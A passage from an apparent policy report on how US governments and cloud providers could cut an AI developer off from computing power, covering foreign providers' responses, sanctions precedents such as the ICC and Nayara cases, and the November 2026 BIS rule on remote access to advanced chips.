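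### What a provider can do before the government acts

A provider may notice signs of danger that officials can't see. Its engineers help large customers set up their clusters and fix problems, and a customer may tell them things that never appear in billing records. The provider can refuse service on a suspicion that would not persuade a judge. It can also write conditions into its contracts, such as requiring developers to share safety test results before a large run continues. Heim and colleagues expect that further research could let a customer prove such facts without revealing its code or data.

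Voluntary refusal is most valuable against a domestic developer, because the government's powers are weakest there. Officials might spend weeks looking for a legal basis for an order against the Texas company in the earlier example, while the company's provider could stop the run the same day if the contract allowed it. The provider's refusal also would not raise the free-speech problem that an official order might, because the First Amendment restricts only the government. This second advantage would disappear if officials coerced the provider into punishing the company for its views. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the government may not suppress speech by coercing private companies.

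If the Texas company then needed five weeks to find another cluster, as Parler did to find another host, officials would have time to seek an injunction or persuade other providers. But the refusal would also warn the company, which might copy its files abroad before any order arrived. The provider could reduce this risk by telling officials before it acts. Federal law lets it disclose a customer's data to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay, although a model still in training may not qualify as such an emergency. Suspending the account, as Amazon said it had done with Parler's, would also be better than closing it, because a suspension lets the provider stop the machines and briefly hold the files while officials decide whether to issue an order.

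## What foreign providers do when a customer is cut off

An American order usually does not bind a cloud company that is foreign-owned and operates abroad without American staff. Such a company commonly responds in one of four ways when a customer turns to it after losing service in the United States. Its choice depends mostly on how much it needs American chips, dollars and software, and on how much the customer will pay.

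| Response | Who tends to choose it | Main incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Comply without being obliged | Firms with American sales, lenders or suppliers | One customer is worth less than access to the United States |
| Take the customer | AI clouds that already have the chips | Large contracts that last for years |
| Build substitutes | Firms in a country where many customers lose service together | Secure demand at home, often with state support |
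| Seek government protection | Customers and providers that matter to their own state | A court or ministry can make obeying the foreign order costly |

### Complying without being obliged

In November 2018 the United States put Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank, back on its sanctions list. Within two weeks Telekom Deutschland, part of Deutsche Telekom, cancelled the phone and internet contracts of the bank's Hamburg branch. No German or European law required this. The branch spent about €2,000 a month on these services, while Deutsche Telekom earned around half its revenue in the United States.

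Few companies would risk half their revenue for a customer paying €2,000 a month. An AI developer paying $29 million a month for 20,000 H100s is much more tempting, especially to a small cloud provider that sells nothing in the United States. But that provider probably bought its chips from Nvidia, a US company, and will want more of them.

Companies also refuse people whom the sanctions don't cover. In December 2018 the American messaging company Slack closed the accounts of people who had merely visited Iran, and later apologised. Refusals can outlast the sanctions too. The United States lifted most of its restrictions on Sudan in 2017, but Access Now's *Sanctions and digital rights* (2023) found that app stores were still difficult to use there and paid services were largely unavailable. Some foreign providers may therefore still refuse to serve a developer that wins its case in court.

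The Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 on data centres abroad made firms outside its direct reach similarly cautious. DayOne, for example, dropped Megaspeed's unit. Lenders delayed loans to a company with a Malaysian data centre and many Chinese clients, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). DAMAC, a company from the United Arab Emirates that reportedly supplies Nvidia computing to Alibaba, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect, according to 정's report for a Korean news site, *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (2026). DAMAC may have had other reasons, but the timing suggests the rule played a part.

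Most data centres in Southeast Asia depend on lenders. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) reports that only 16% of the region's data centres are self-built, compared with 48% of live capacity in the United States. The rest of the region's data centres belong to companies that lease out space and pay for construction mainly with bank loans. A landlord that wanted to keep a sanctioned tenant would also have to persuade its bank.

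### Taking the customer

Chinese AI companies have easily found foreign cloud providers willing to rent them American-designed chips. These rentals were generally legal until November 2026, so the companies' situation differs somewhat from that of a developer under sanctions. But the rentals do show how readily providers will serve such customers when nobody threatens to punish them.

Journalists have described three deals that give an idea of the scale. The last column counts one Nvidia B200 chip as about 2.5 H100s, the ratio used in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

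| Customer | Where the chips are | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | Indonesia | About 2,300 from Nvidia's Blackwell series | About 6,000 |
| Tencent | A Japanese cloud provider | 15,000 B200s | About 37,500 |
| ByteDance, the parent of TikTok | Malaysia, through Aolani Cloud | About 36,000 B200s planned | About 90,000 |

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) is the source for the first two and puts Tencent's deal at $1.2 billion. The ByteDance plan could involve more than $2.5 billion of hardware, according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips*. Aolani was operating only about $100 million of hardware at the time, so most of those chips were still to come.

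These deals add up to roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents. Estimates of everything Chinese companies rent are several times higher, and they rely heavily on guesswork.

| Estimate | Chinese rentals, in H100-equivalents | Range or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| King, May 2026 | Probably about 670,000 | Up to 9 million, if China rented everything on the market |
| ChinaTalk | About 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
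| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | About 1 million at the end of 2026 | 2.8 million at the end of 2027 if earlier trends had continued |

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) bases its low estimate on reported deals and its high estimate on all the computing power that providers offer commercially. ChinaTalk instead assigned a range to each known or suspected project, added a multiplier for undiscovered ones, and simulated many random combinations. Its largest uncertainty was a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. Figures from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cited in 정's article, imply that China rents a little under a quarter of its AI computing power. According to Garcia Herrero, about two-thirds of that rented power is in Southeast Asia.

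These totals are a poor guide to what a sanctioned developer could keep because of the Oracle cluster. Oracle is American, so a blocking order would probably force it to stop serving the developer, unless a foreign subsidiary could run the cluster without American help. The US government would find it harder to cut off access to chips owned by a Singaporean or Japanese company.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use these overseas chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. That seems wrong for a cluster on one site, because the chips exchange results inside the data centre and a developer in Beijing can wait an extra fraction of a second for a progress report. The delay would matter if a company split one run between China and Malaysia. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models mainly on Nvidia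 chips in Southeast Asia.

Providers are attracted by tenants that sign for five to seven years, and a landlord with a lot of Chinese business can't easily replace it. Garcia Herrero estimates that Chinese owners or tenants account for 32% of live data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, and for 63% if every unidentified tenant is Chinese. The share is above 45% in Malaysia and Thailand.

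Nvidia has an interest in these rentals too. In a statement quoted in Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*, the company argued that export rules deliberately allow clouds outside controlled countries, and that losing those clouds' business would give the Asian market to foreign competitors.

Customers respond quickly when they expect a restriction. In early November 2026, before the new rule, Chinese companies began contacting operators abroad to reserve Nvidia chips, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). They feared that the Megaspeed scandal would help a bill on remote access pass the Senate. A developer that expects a cutoff could also reserve chips abroad, and its contract might be in force before the order arrived.

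Providers looked for other buyers just as quickly once serving these customers threatened their chip supply. By 25 November, Asian data centres were offering US buyers capacity meant for Chinese customers, according to the head of Liquid Compute, a New York start-up building an exchange for computing power, in Stan (2026), *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*. He has a commercial interest in such trades and wouldn't name the sellers, but his company's price index is consistent with his account. The rent for a B300, Nvidia's top processor, fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19.

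### Building substitutes in Russia

Russia offers the longest record of what happens after foreign clouds leave. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Amazon and Google stopped accepting new Russian cloud customers, and Microsoft suspended new sales. Most existing customers initially kept their services. SAP, the German business software company, announced it would close its Russian cloud.

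Kommersant, a Russian newspaper, reported that month that officials initially feared running out of data storage within about two months. They discussed taking over equipment left behind by departing foreign companies. The feared collapse did not happen, and Russian companies moved to domestic providers such as Cloud.ru (owned by the bank Sber), Rostelecom, Yandex Cloud and Selectel.

Existing customers began losing more services in March 2024, when Microsoft started withdrawing some of its cloud products from Russian companies after an EU ban on supplying them with business software. An American ban followed on 12 June. OFAC's *Publication of Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations Determination* (2024) sets out its terms. Americans may not provide anyone in Russia with IT consultancy or design services, or with technical support or cloud services for business management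 software or design and manufacturing software. Russian subsidiaries of American companies are exempt.

OFAC gave three months' notice of the ban, which took effect on 12 September 2024. Notion, an American company that makes note-taking and planning software, closed its Russian customers' workspaces three days earlier. Customers had nearly three months to copy their files.

The Russian cloud market grew rapidly throughout this period. The research firm iKS-Consulting put the domestic market for cloud infrastructure at about 121 billion roubles in 2023, up 34%, and at about 166 billion in 2024, up 36%. Consumer prices rose by about 9.5% in 2024, so real growth that year was close to 25%. The departures of 2022, Russian rules against foreign software in critical infrastructure, and ordinary demand all contributed. The American ban alone can't explain the growth, because the market was growing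 almost as fast before it.

Replacing the software was harder than replacing the servers. The Russian company 1C already sold accounting and management programs to much of the country, but many large firms had built their operations around SAP. Some kept running their copies of SAP's programs on their own machines without support. A customer that has only used a program through the cloud can't do this once its account closes, because it has no copy.

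This is encouraging for a developer that needs a website or a payroll system, but much less so for one that needs to train a large model. At 2024 exchange rates, Russia's entire cloud infrastructure market was worth about $1.8 billion a year, less than the hardware for ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would cost. The 2024 ban also did not cover simply renting processors, so its effects provide little direct evidence about AI training.

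Russian companies could not make advanced AI chips, so they imported them through intermediaries. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company, Shreya Life Sciences, had shipped 1,111 high-end Dell servers to Russia between April and August. Each server of that model holds eight AI chips, for a total of almost 9,000. Those chips would make a useful cluster if they ended up in one place, but a year later Anthropic was using the equivalent of more than a million H100s.

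### China's substitutes

China has a far better chance of replacing American computing power because it designs and makes its own AI chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had supplied chips equivalent to about 904,000 Nvidia H100s, with Huawei's two main chips accounting for about 700,000 of that total. The estimate assumes that the chips perform as advertised, which few outsiders have tested.

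The newer Chinese chips are still slow. Garcia Herrero puts Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 at 55% to 75% below an H100 in performance, and the H100 dates from 2022. Matching 20,000 H100s would therefore take about 44,000 to 80,000 of these chips, and more electricity. Production is also limited because SMIC, China's main chipmaker, has to divide its factory capacity among AI, phone and car chips.

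Chinese developers expect delays. Moonshot AI thinks that without foreign computing power the gap between its major models would grow from six months to more than a year, according to 정. Zhipu, another developer, was having difficulty with a model it had planned to release in November. Both companies have a reason to complain about the restrictions, but the estimate fits the hardware figures. Yicai Global quotes an industry insider who expects the large internet companies to build with Chinese chips next year despite slower progress and lower returns, because none dares fall behind.

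A foreign cloud provider could also stop depending on the United States by installing Chinese chips. Some operators in Southeast Asia are considering this, but they would have to wait because, as Tan points out, Chinese chipmakers can barely supply their own market. If that shortage ended, Washington would lose much of its influence over clouds abroad.

### The International Criminal Court

In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions on the International Criminal Court, which had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Treasury added the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, to its sanctions list the same month. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

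Microsoft disputes part of the story, saying it never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. But it also said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. So Khan lost his account, while the court as a whole kept its service. The distinction is important because American sanctions applied to Khan and not to his employer. Microsoft did not say whether it or the court had closed the account.

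Others at the court had similar problems. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge whom the Treasury listed in August, told *Le Monde* that companies such as Amazon and PayPal had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. He also said that banks outside the United States often drop listed people. These banks were complying with the listing in Europe without being obliged to, even though Guillou is a serving judge of a court that nearly every European country supports.

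In response, the ICC confirmed in October 2025 that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a German state-owned company. Office software is easier to replace than an AI cluster, and the court had months to arrange the switch.

### Nayara Energy in India

On 18 July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft owns 49%. Four days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services. Neither the United States nor India had sanctioned Nayara, and EU sanctions don't generally bind an American company that serves an Indian customer in India. But Microsoft has European subsidiaries and staff, who must obey EU sanctions.

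Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court on 28 July, arguing that it had paid for its licences and that Microsoft was withholding Nayara's data. Meanwhile, it moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, so the court never ruled on whether Microsoft could suspend them.

The threat of a court order at home seems to have worked in two days. Nayara was in a strong position because it runs one of India's largest refineries and the Indian government had said it does not recognise sanctions by individual states or blocs. Microsoft also has a large business in India to protect. An AI developer that its government considers a national champion might get the same help, but an obscure start-up probably would not.

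### Europe's move towards its own clouds

Microsoft tried to reassure its European customers even before the reports about Khan's email. On 30 April 2025 it promised to contest "promptly and vigorously", including in court, any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. It said it would write this commitment into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. It also promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland, for European partners to use if it had to suspend those operations.

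Microsoft has promised to sue if it is ordered to suspend operations in Europe, but it did not say it would disobey if it lost. A sanctions listing usually names one customer, so a European AI developer on OFAC's list could lose its account while the rest of Europe's cloud ran normally. The pledge probably would not apply in that case. Even if it did, Microsoft would probably have to cut the developer off while the lawsuit continued.

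Amazon went further structurally in January 2026, when it opened a separate European cloud in the German state of Brandenburg. The cloud has European subsidiaries and staff who live in the EU, and it can keep running if it loses its connection to the rest of Amazon. These are the conditions under which a foreign subsidiary might lawfully serve a customer that its American parent must refuse. But Amazon built the cloud to protect European customers and is unlikely to use it to defy the Treasury. The cloud's chips and much of its software still come from the United States.

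Synergy Research Group estimated that purely European providers had 15% of the European cloud market in 2024, down from 29% in 2017, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70%. The EU hopes to change this by building up to five "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. If all five opened, a European developer could train a very large model without an American cloud. But the chips would almost certainly come from Nvidia or another American firm, so the US government could still block further sales.

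EU legislation has so far done more to help customers leave a cloud provider than to create new providers. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, generally lets a customer switch with no more than two months' notice, followed by a transition of up to 30 days. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching. These rules would help a company worried about a future order, but a process that can take 90 days is much too slow for one whose service has just ended. The European Commission also planned a Cloud and AI Development Act to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, but it had not become law by early December 2026.

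Host governments in Southeast Asia have taken the opposite course, because their data centres can't grow without American chips. Malaysia told 117 approved projects to comply with the November 2026 rule, according to Stan. It was also considering a law that would make data centres disclose who operates them and which AI chips they import. A Chinese tenant in a Johor data centre can therefore expect little protection from the Malaysian government. Indonesia promised to carry out the rule, and Singapore sought trusted access to the chips, according to Huxiu's *美国芯片新规对东南亚数据中心投资的影响* (2026).

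### Laws against obeying foreign orders

Some governments penalise companies for following another country's sanctions. The EU's blocking statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with the American laws listed in its annex, which mainly concern Cuba and Iran. Each member state sets its own penalties, but a company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage its interests. European courts cannot enforce American judgments based on those laws, and a company that suffers losses because of the laws can sue whoever caused them.

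Bank Melli used the statute against Telekom Deutschland. In December 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company may normally end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests it did so to comply with a listed American law, the company must prove it had another motive. The court also held that the German judges must weigh the economic loss to Telekom, and can decline to restore a contract if that loss would be disproportionate. A provider with large American sales could make the same argument against a single cut-off customer.

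The statute would not help most AI developers. When Trump issued the order against the ICC, the statute's annex covered neither that order nor American export controls. The Commission can add laws to the annex, and Guillou and others asked it to add the ICC order. Adding the law that authorizes most American sanctions would be far more drastic, since thousands of European companies would then have to choose between breaking American law and breaking European law.

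China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 is broader, forbidding organisations and individuals to carry out, or help carry out, discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and organisations. Those harmed can sue in a Chinese court to stop the conduct and get compensation. If a Singaporean cloud provider dropped a Chinese AI developer because OFAC had listed it, the developer could sue. The provider would risk any property or business it had in China, though a provider with nothing there could largely ignore the judgment.

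Beijing has other ways to punish companies for complying with American restrictions. In February 2025 it put PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, on its list of "unreliable entities" after accusing the company of boycotting cotton from Xinjiang. The United States bans imports from the region made with forced labour. But the fear of losing access to dollars can outweigh the fear of Chinese penalties. Banks in Hong Kong, including branches of Chinese state banks, would presumably have liked to serve Carrie Lam, then the city's leader, but she said in November 2020 that she had no bank account because of American sanctions and was receiving her salary in cash.

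State retaliation probably protects customers better than these lawsuits do. When the United States extended export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets. The two governments then suspended both measures for a year, according to Tan. Cutting off one of China's leading AI companies could provoke the same response, and American officials would have to decide whether stopping the training run was worth the retaliation.

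### How much computing power would be left

Applying the ownership and location shares given earlier to Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents gives a rough estimate of how much compute a customer could still use.

If only data centres in the United States refuse the customer, 28% of the total remains. If all American-owned providers refuse, wherever their machines are, 20% remains. This subtracts the 71% that the five big companies own, by Epoch AI's count, and an assumed 9% for other American firms. Chinese companies own about 5% of the total, and everyone else owns the other 15%. If firms in allied countries own half of that 15% and also refuse, 12.5% remains.

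Most of this computing power is not available to rent. King estimated that providers offer about 9 million of 20 million H100-equivalents commercially, after excluding what the leading American laboratories use. The table uses the same 45% share abroad, along with an assumption, which no data supports, that 5% of the rentable chips are free in a given month.

| Who refuses | Share left | Total left | Offered for rent | Free that month |
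|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres in the United States | 28% | 4.8 million | 2.2 million | 108,000 |
| All American-owned providers | 20% | 3.4 million | 1.5 million | 77,000 |
| American and allied providers | 12.5% | 2.1 million | 960,000 | 48,000 |

OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Every total in the third column is larger than that, but the free capacity would replace only 3% to 6% of OpenAI's compute, so a developer of that size could not move abroad in a month, however much it paid.

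A developer that needs 20,000 H100s may not find them in one place, even though each row has more free chips than that. The free chips belong to many companies in many countries, and a large training run needs them together. Suppose the largest free cluster holds a tenth of the total, which is 10,800, 7,700 or 4,800 chips depending on the row. A run that takes 30 days on 20,000 H100s would then take about 56, 78 or 125 days. A developer that needs only 200 chips would hardly notice the difference between the rows.

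The developer's nationality also matters. Chinese companies own about 40% of what is left in the last row, and they might well make room for a Chinese developer. They would be less likely to make room for the Texas company, which might also hesitate to put its model on their machines.

Providers have little spare capacity because tenants sign long contracts and clusters are rarely built without a customer in mind. A provider can't evict a tenant in the third year of a seven-year contract just because someone else offers more. Adding chips is also slow. According to Stan, new orders for B300s were taking 26 to 40 weeks to arrive in November 2026. Even after prices fell that month, renting one cost 58% more than a year earlier, which suggests that few were idle.

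Free capacity can change suddenly when many customers lose service at once. If Chinese companies had to give up a tenth of the million or so H100-equivalents they rent, about 100,000 would come onto the market, nearly doubling the free capacity in the first row. Much of it would be in large clusters already set up for AI training. A non-Chinese developer that lost its American provider in late 2026 would therefore have found a replacement more easily than a year earlier.

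## Extending the cutoff to data centres abroad

The United States can't order a Malaysian or Brazilian cloud company to drop a customer, as it can order Amazon. But it has three ways to make serving that customer costly or illegal. It can restrict the American-designed chips in the company's data centres, threaten to sanction the company itself, or persuade the company's government to issue a matching order.

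| Method | What a provider risks by serving the customer | Providers it hardly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | New American chips, and lawful use of the ones it has | Those that use Chinese chips or don't plan to expand |
| Secondary sanctions | Dollar payments, American suppliers and most international banks | Those that do business mainly inside China |
| Matching orders | Penalties at home | Those in countries that don't join |

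### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Chip controls are the most developed of the three. A company based in China already needed a licence to receive advanced American chips anywhere outside the United States, even at a subsidiary in Singapore (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau*, 2026). But it could rent the same chips in Singapore without a licence, because BIS had long held that renting out computing power is not an export.

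The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed this gap with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026 and added section 744.24 to the export regulations. An interim final rule binds companies before the agency takes comments, which BIS will accept until 19 January 2027. BIS relied on the 2018 export control statute to issue the rule without advance notice, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

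Under section 744.24, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply a "significant volume" of computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. Group D:5 contained 22 countries in January 2025, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework*. BIS decides licence applications case by case.

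The rule controls renting without calling it an export. One way it does this is by requiring a licence for an in-country transfer, which is a change of user or use within one foreign country. Suppose a Malaysian data centre buys chips for European customers and a year later starts renting them to a Chinese company. The chips haven't moved, but their use has changed, so the owner or operator needs a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this applies even to an operator that took no part in the original sale.

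Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, but American export law covers foreign-made chips that depend on certain American technology or equipment. A foreign product is normally exempt if controlled American parts make up only a small share of it. Section 744.24 allows no such exception, so a server that a Malaysian company builds around Nvidia chips remains subject to American export controls.

### What exporters and data centres have to know

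"Knowledge" has the same broad meaning as in BIS's rules on support for weapons, so a company can't escape the requirement by deliberately avoiding the facts. The test applies at the time of each transaction.

Suppose a server maker sells 2,000 chips to a Thai data centre whose only known tenant is a Singapore company with a Chinese parent. If the server maker has seen the tenant's ownership records, it needs a licence. If it avoided asking who the tenant was because it suspected the answer, BIS could still treat it as having known. If it had no sign of a Chinese customer, it has probably done nothing wrong, but the data centre will need a licence before serving the tenant.

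BIS also expects chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in Macau or the D:5 countries. This goes further than the licence requirement, which depends on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Chinese investor with a 10% stake in a Singaporean start-up would not trigger the licence requirement, but BIS would still expect the data centre to find out about the investor. The rule also covers indirect access, so a data centre can't avoid it by renting to a reseller that it knows supplies a Chinese developer.

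A data centre that was already serving such customers before the rule has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If it keeps serving them without one after that, it will "face future export restrictions". This wording suggests that BIS would respond mainly by withholding new chips, which would be a serious threat to a growing company but not to one with no plans to expand.

### How much computing a Chinese customer can still rent

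A volume of computing is "significant" if its aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of chip power, exceeds 12,000,000. An H100's TPP is 1,979 trillion operations per second times 8 bits, or about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or about 300 of Nvidia's newer B200s at ChinaTalk's ratio. Chinese customers in the same data centre apparently count together towards the threshold.

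This limit is low compared with Chinese rentals abroad. Tencent's reported deal in Japan is about 50 times the threshold, and INF Tech's in Indonesia is about eight times. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the November rule formally repeals, would have treated up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) for one buyer as a small amount with no significant security risk, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025).

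In 16-bit arithmetic, 12,000,000 TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second at the chips' rated speed. A training run that reaches 40% of the rated speed, a reasonable figure for large runs, performs about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. TPP is speed multiplied by bit length, so a developer that trains in 8-bit arithmetic gets twice as many operations from the same allowance.

| Size of training run | Time at the threshold, 16-bit | Time at the threshold, 8-bit |
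|---|---|---|
| 10²³ operations | 4 days | 2 days |
| 10²⁴ operations | 39 days | 19 days |
| 10²⁵ operations | About a year | About six months |
| 10²⁶ operations | More than ten years | More than five years |

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. This is an upper limit, so some of these models may have taken far fewer. But even 3 × 10²⁵ operations would take more than three years at the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic. The threshold therefore seems low enough to keep a Chinese developer from training a frontier model from scratch at one foreign site.

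A threshold of 10²⁴ operations is less effective against a developer that starts from someone else's model. Many companies publish the weights of capable models, and training them further can take far fewer operations than that. A developer that wanted to improve such a model at one dangerous task could probably do so in weeks without crossing the threshold.

Better training methods will also weaken the limit. If developers each year needed only a third as many operations as the year before to get the same result, the run that takes over ten years in the table would take about 14 months with methods from two years later, and less than five months with methods from three years later. BIS would have to lower the threshold regularly to keep the same effect.

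### Linked data centres

A developer could try to rent just under the limit at each of several data centres. It would need 27 of them to collect 20,000 H100s. BIS anticipated this by adding up the computing in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider whether theirs qualify, and names the threshold and how sites are added up as key issues for comments.

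The definition is easiest to apply to one company with three buildings near Johor, and harder to apply when 27 unrelated companies each rent 750 chips to the same customer, which connects the chips itself over the internet. Each operator might not know about the others.

A large training run works poorly across such scattered sites, though some newer methods need much less communication between chips. Reinforcement learning is also easier to divide, because separate sites can generate a model's answers and send them to one cluster that updates the model. Scattered chips are more useful to a developer than they were a few years ago, but they would still be a slow and inconvenient replacement for a 20,000-chip cluster.

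### The exemption for recommendation systems

Chinese companies may still rent as many chips as they like for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a customer. BIS thinks these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The data centre must report this use, and the customer can't use the computing for anything else, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

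The exemption spares online shops and social media companies much disruption, but the same chips can train a language model. A company with 20,000 chips for recommendations could switch them to that job overnight by changing the software, and the host would still see busy chips and the same monthly bill. The host would probably need access to the company's code, or to inspect its work regularly, to be confident that the company was complying.

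ByteDance is the obvious test case, because TikTok relies on recommendations and the company also develops large language models. Oracle will need a licence to keep running its big Johor cluster for ByteDance after 17 February, unless ByteDance uses the cluster only for recommendations.

### Licences for five countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of these countries, whoever the final customer is. BIS considers chips sent there more likely than normal to be diverted to restricted users. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser, so BIS could respond quickly if Chinese customers moved to, say, India.

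*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies with American headquarters are exempt from this licence requirement if they file monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore ship chips to its own Malaysian data centre without a licence, although it would still need one under section 744.24 to serve a Chinese developer above the threshold. A Malaysian competitor needs a licence for the chips even if all its customers are Malaysian hospitals.

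This gives BIS considerable power over a future cutoff. The bureau can ask applicants in these countries whom they intend to serve, and could refuse or limit licences for companies that keep serving a developer it wants to stop. American-owned providers also gain an advantage in the region, and they are the ones Washington can most easily order to drop a customer.

The rule also makes it harder for companies in countries now subject to the licence requirement to design their own replacement chips. Factories must already presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI processors unless the designer can show otherwise, and the rule removes some of the ways designers in these countries can do that.

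### Data centres inside the United States

Section 744.24 applies to data centres "wherever located", but it doesn't appear to cover renting out chips in American data centres. A licence is required only for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, which the regulations define as a change within a foreign country. None of these happens when an American cloud company buys chips for a data centre in Virginia and rents them to a customer in Shanghai. BIS also describes its aim as controlling computing power in foreign data centres.

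In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, explained that BIS has few tools for restricting remote access to data centres in the United States. A sale to a company operating there is not an export, even if the buyer is a foreign company's subsidiary. The November rule didn't change this. But if a domestic site were linked to one abroad, its chips might count towards the foreign site's total.

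A Chinese developer that loses its cluster in Johor can therefore legally look for one in Virginia, unless sanctions or some other restriction apply to it. This flaw is less serious than it sounds, even though about 72% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. For a government that may later want to cut the developer off, Virginia is a far better place for the developer's chips, because a sanctions listing would stop service there the same day and American investigators could obtain the provider's records.

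The Carnegie Endowment suggested that the US government may have had similar reasons for leaving cloud access open. Having Chinese customers on American clouds lets the government see some of what Chinese technology companies are doing, brings American providers business, and leaves the government the option of cutting off access later. Under the November rule, the government gives up some of these benefits abroad, where Chinese companies may respond by moving to hosts that use Chinese chips.

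### A restriction by headquarters

The November rule covers customers according to where they are based, whatever they are training. A host needs a licence to rent 5,000 chips to a Chinese company for a translation model, but not to rent the same chips to a Swiss or Texan company for a model that designs pathogens. If an American court stopped the Texan company's training run at home, section 744.24 would not prevent the company from renting chips in Malaysia, though the court order might.

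Under the headquarters test, BIS doesn't have to identify dangerous projects or prove what a model is for, and a new Chinese developer is covered from its first day. But a developer might move its headquarters to Singapore and keep its engineers in China. Hosts would then have to decide whether the move was genuine or the company still had a Chinese parent. Because ownership and control matter under the rule, such a move should at least make hosts suspicious.

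BIS could adapt the rule to stop a named developer by requiring a licence whenever a data centre abroad is to provide that developer, whatever its nationality, with computing above a set threshold. This would be the closest to a worldwide cutoff that export law allows, because almost every large foreign cloud uses chips that BIS controls. BIS would need to set the threshold well below 12,000,000 TPP if the danger came from modifying an existing model.

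The repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule may make it easier for a developer to take an unfinished model abroad. It removed the rule's export-control category for the weights of certain advanced models, though the government had never enforced it. A sanctions listing would still freeze a listed developer's files, and BIS could still impose a licence requirement on a particular company by letter, as it has done with chips.

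### Past rentals and BIS's authority

The rule contains claims about the legal status of earlier AI data centres that served Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". They could matter a great deal to operators that spent billions of dollars assuming such rentals were legal. If BIS treated a past rental as a violation, it could seek penalties or refuse new licences on that basis.

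Operators have a good defence, because BIS's advisory opinions allowed such rentals before the November rule, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A court would probably hesitate to punish a company for following the agency's published position, though that position would not protect a company that hid who received the chips.

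A data centre might also challenge BIS's authority to impose the new restriction. A perceived gap in BIS's powers helped the Remote Access Security Act pass the House, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The data centre could argue that the House would not have needed the bill if BIS already had this power. BIS would reply that it is regulating what people do with exported chips, which the 2018 statute clearly allows.

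BIS seems to have the stronger argument for chips that a company has not yet shipped. Its argument is weaker when a foreign owner bought the chips years ago and is only signing up a new tenant, because the "transfer" then looks very much like a cloud service. Few companies are likely to test the question in court, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act, and a data centre operator that sues BIS will probably also be asking it for permission to buy chips.

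### Reactions and doubts about enforcement

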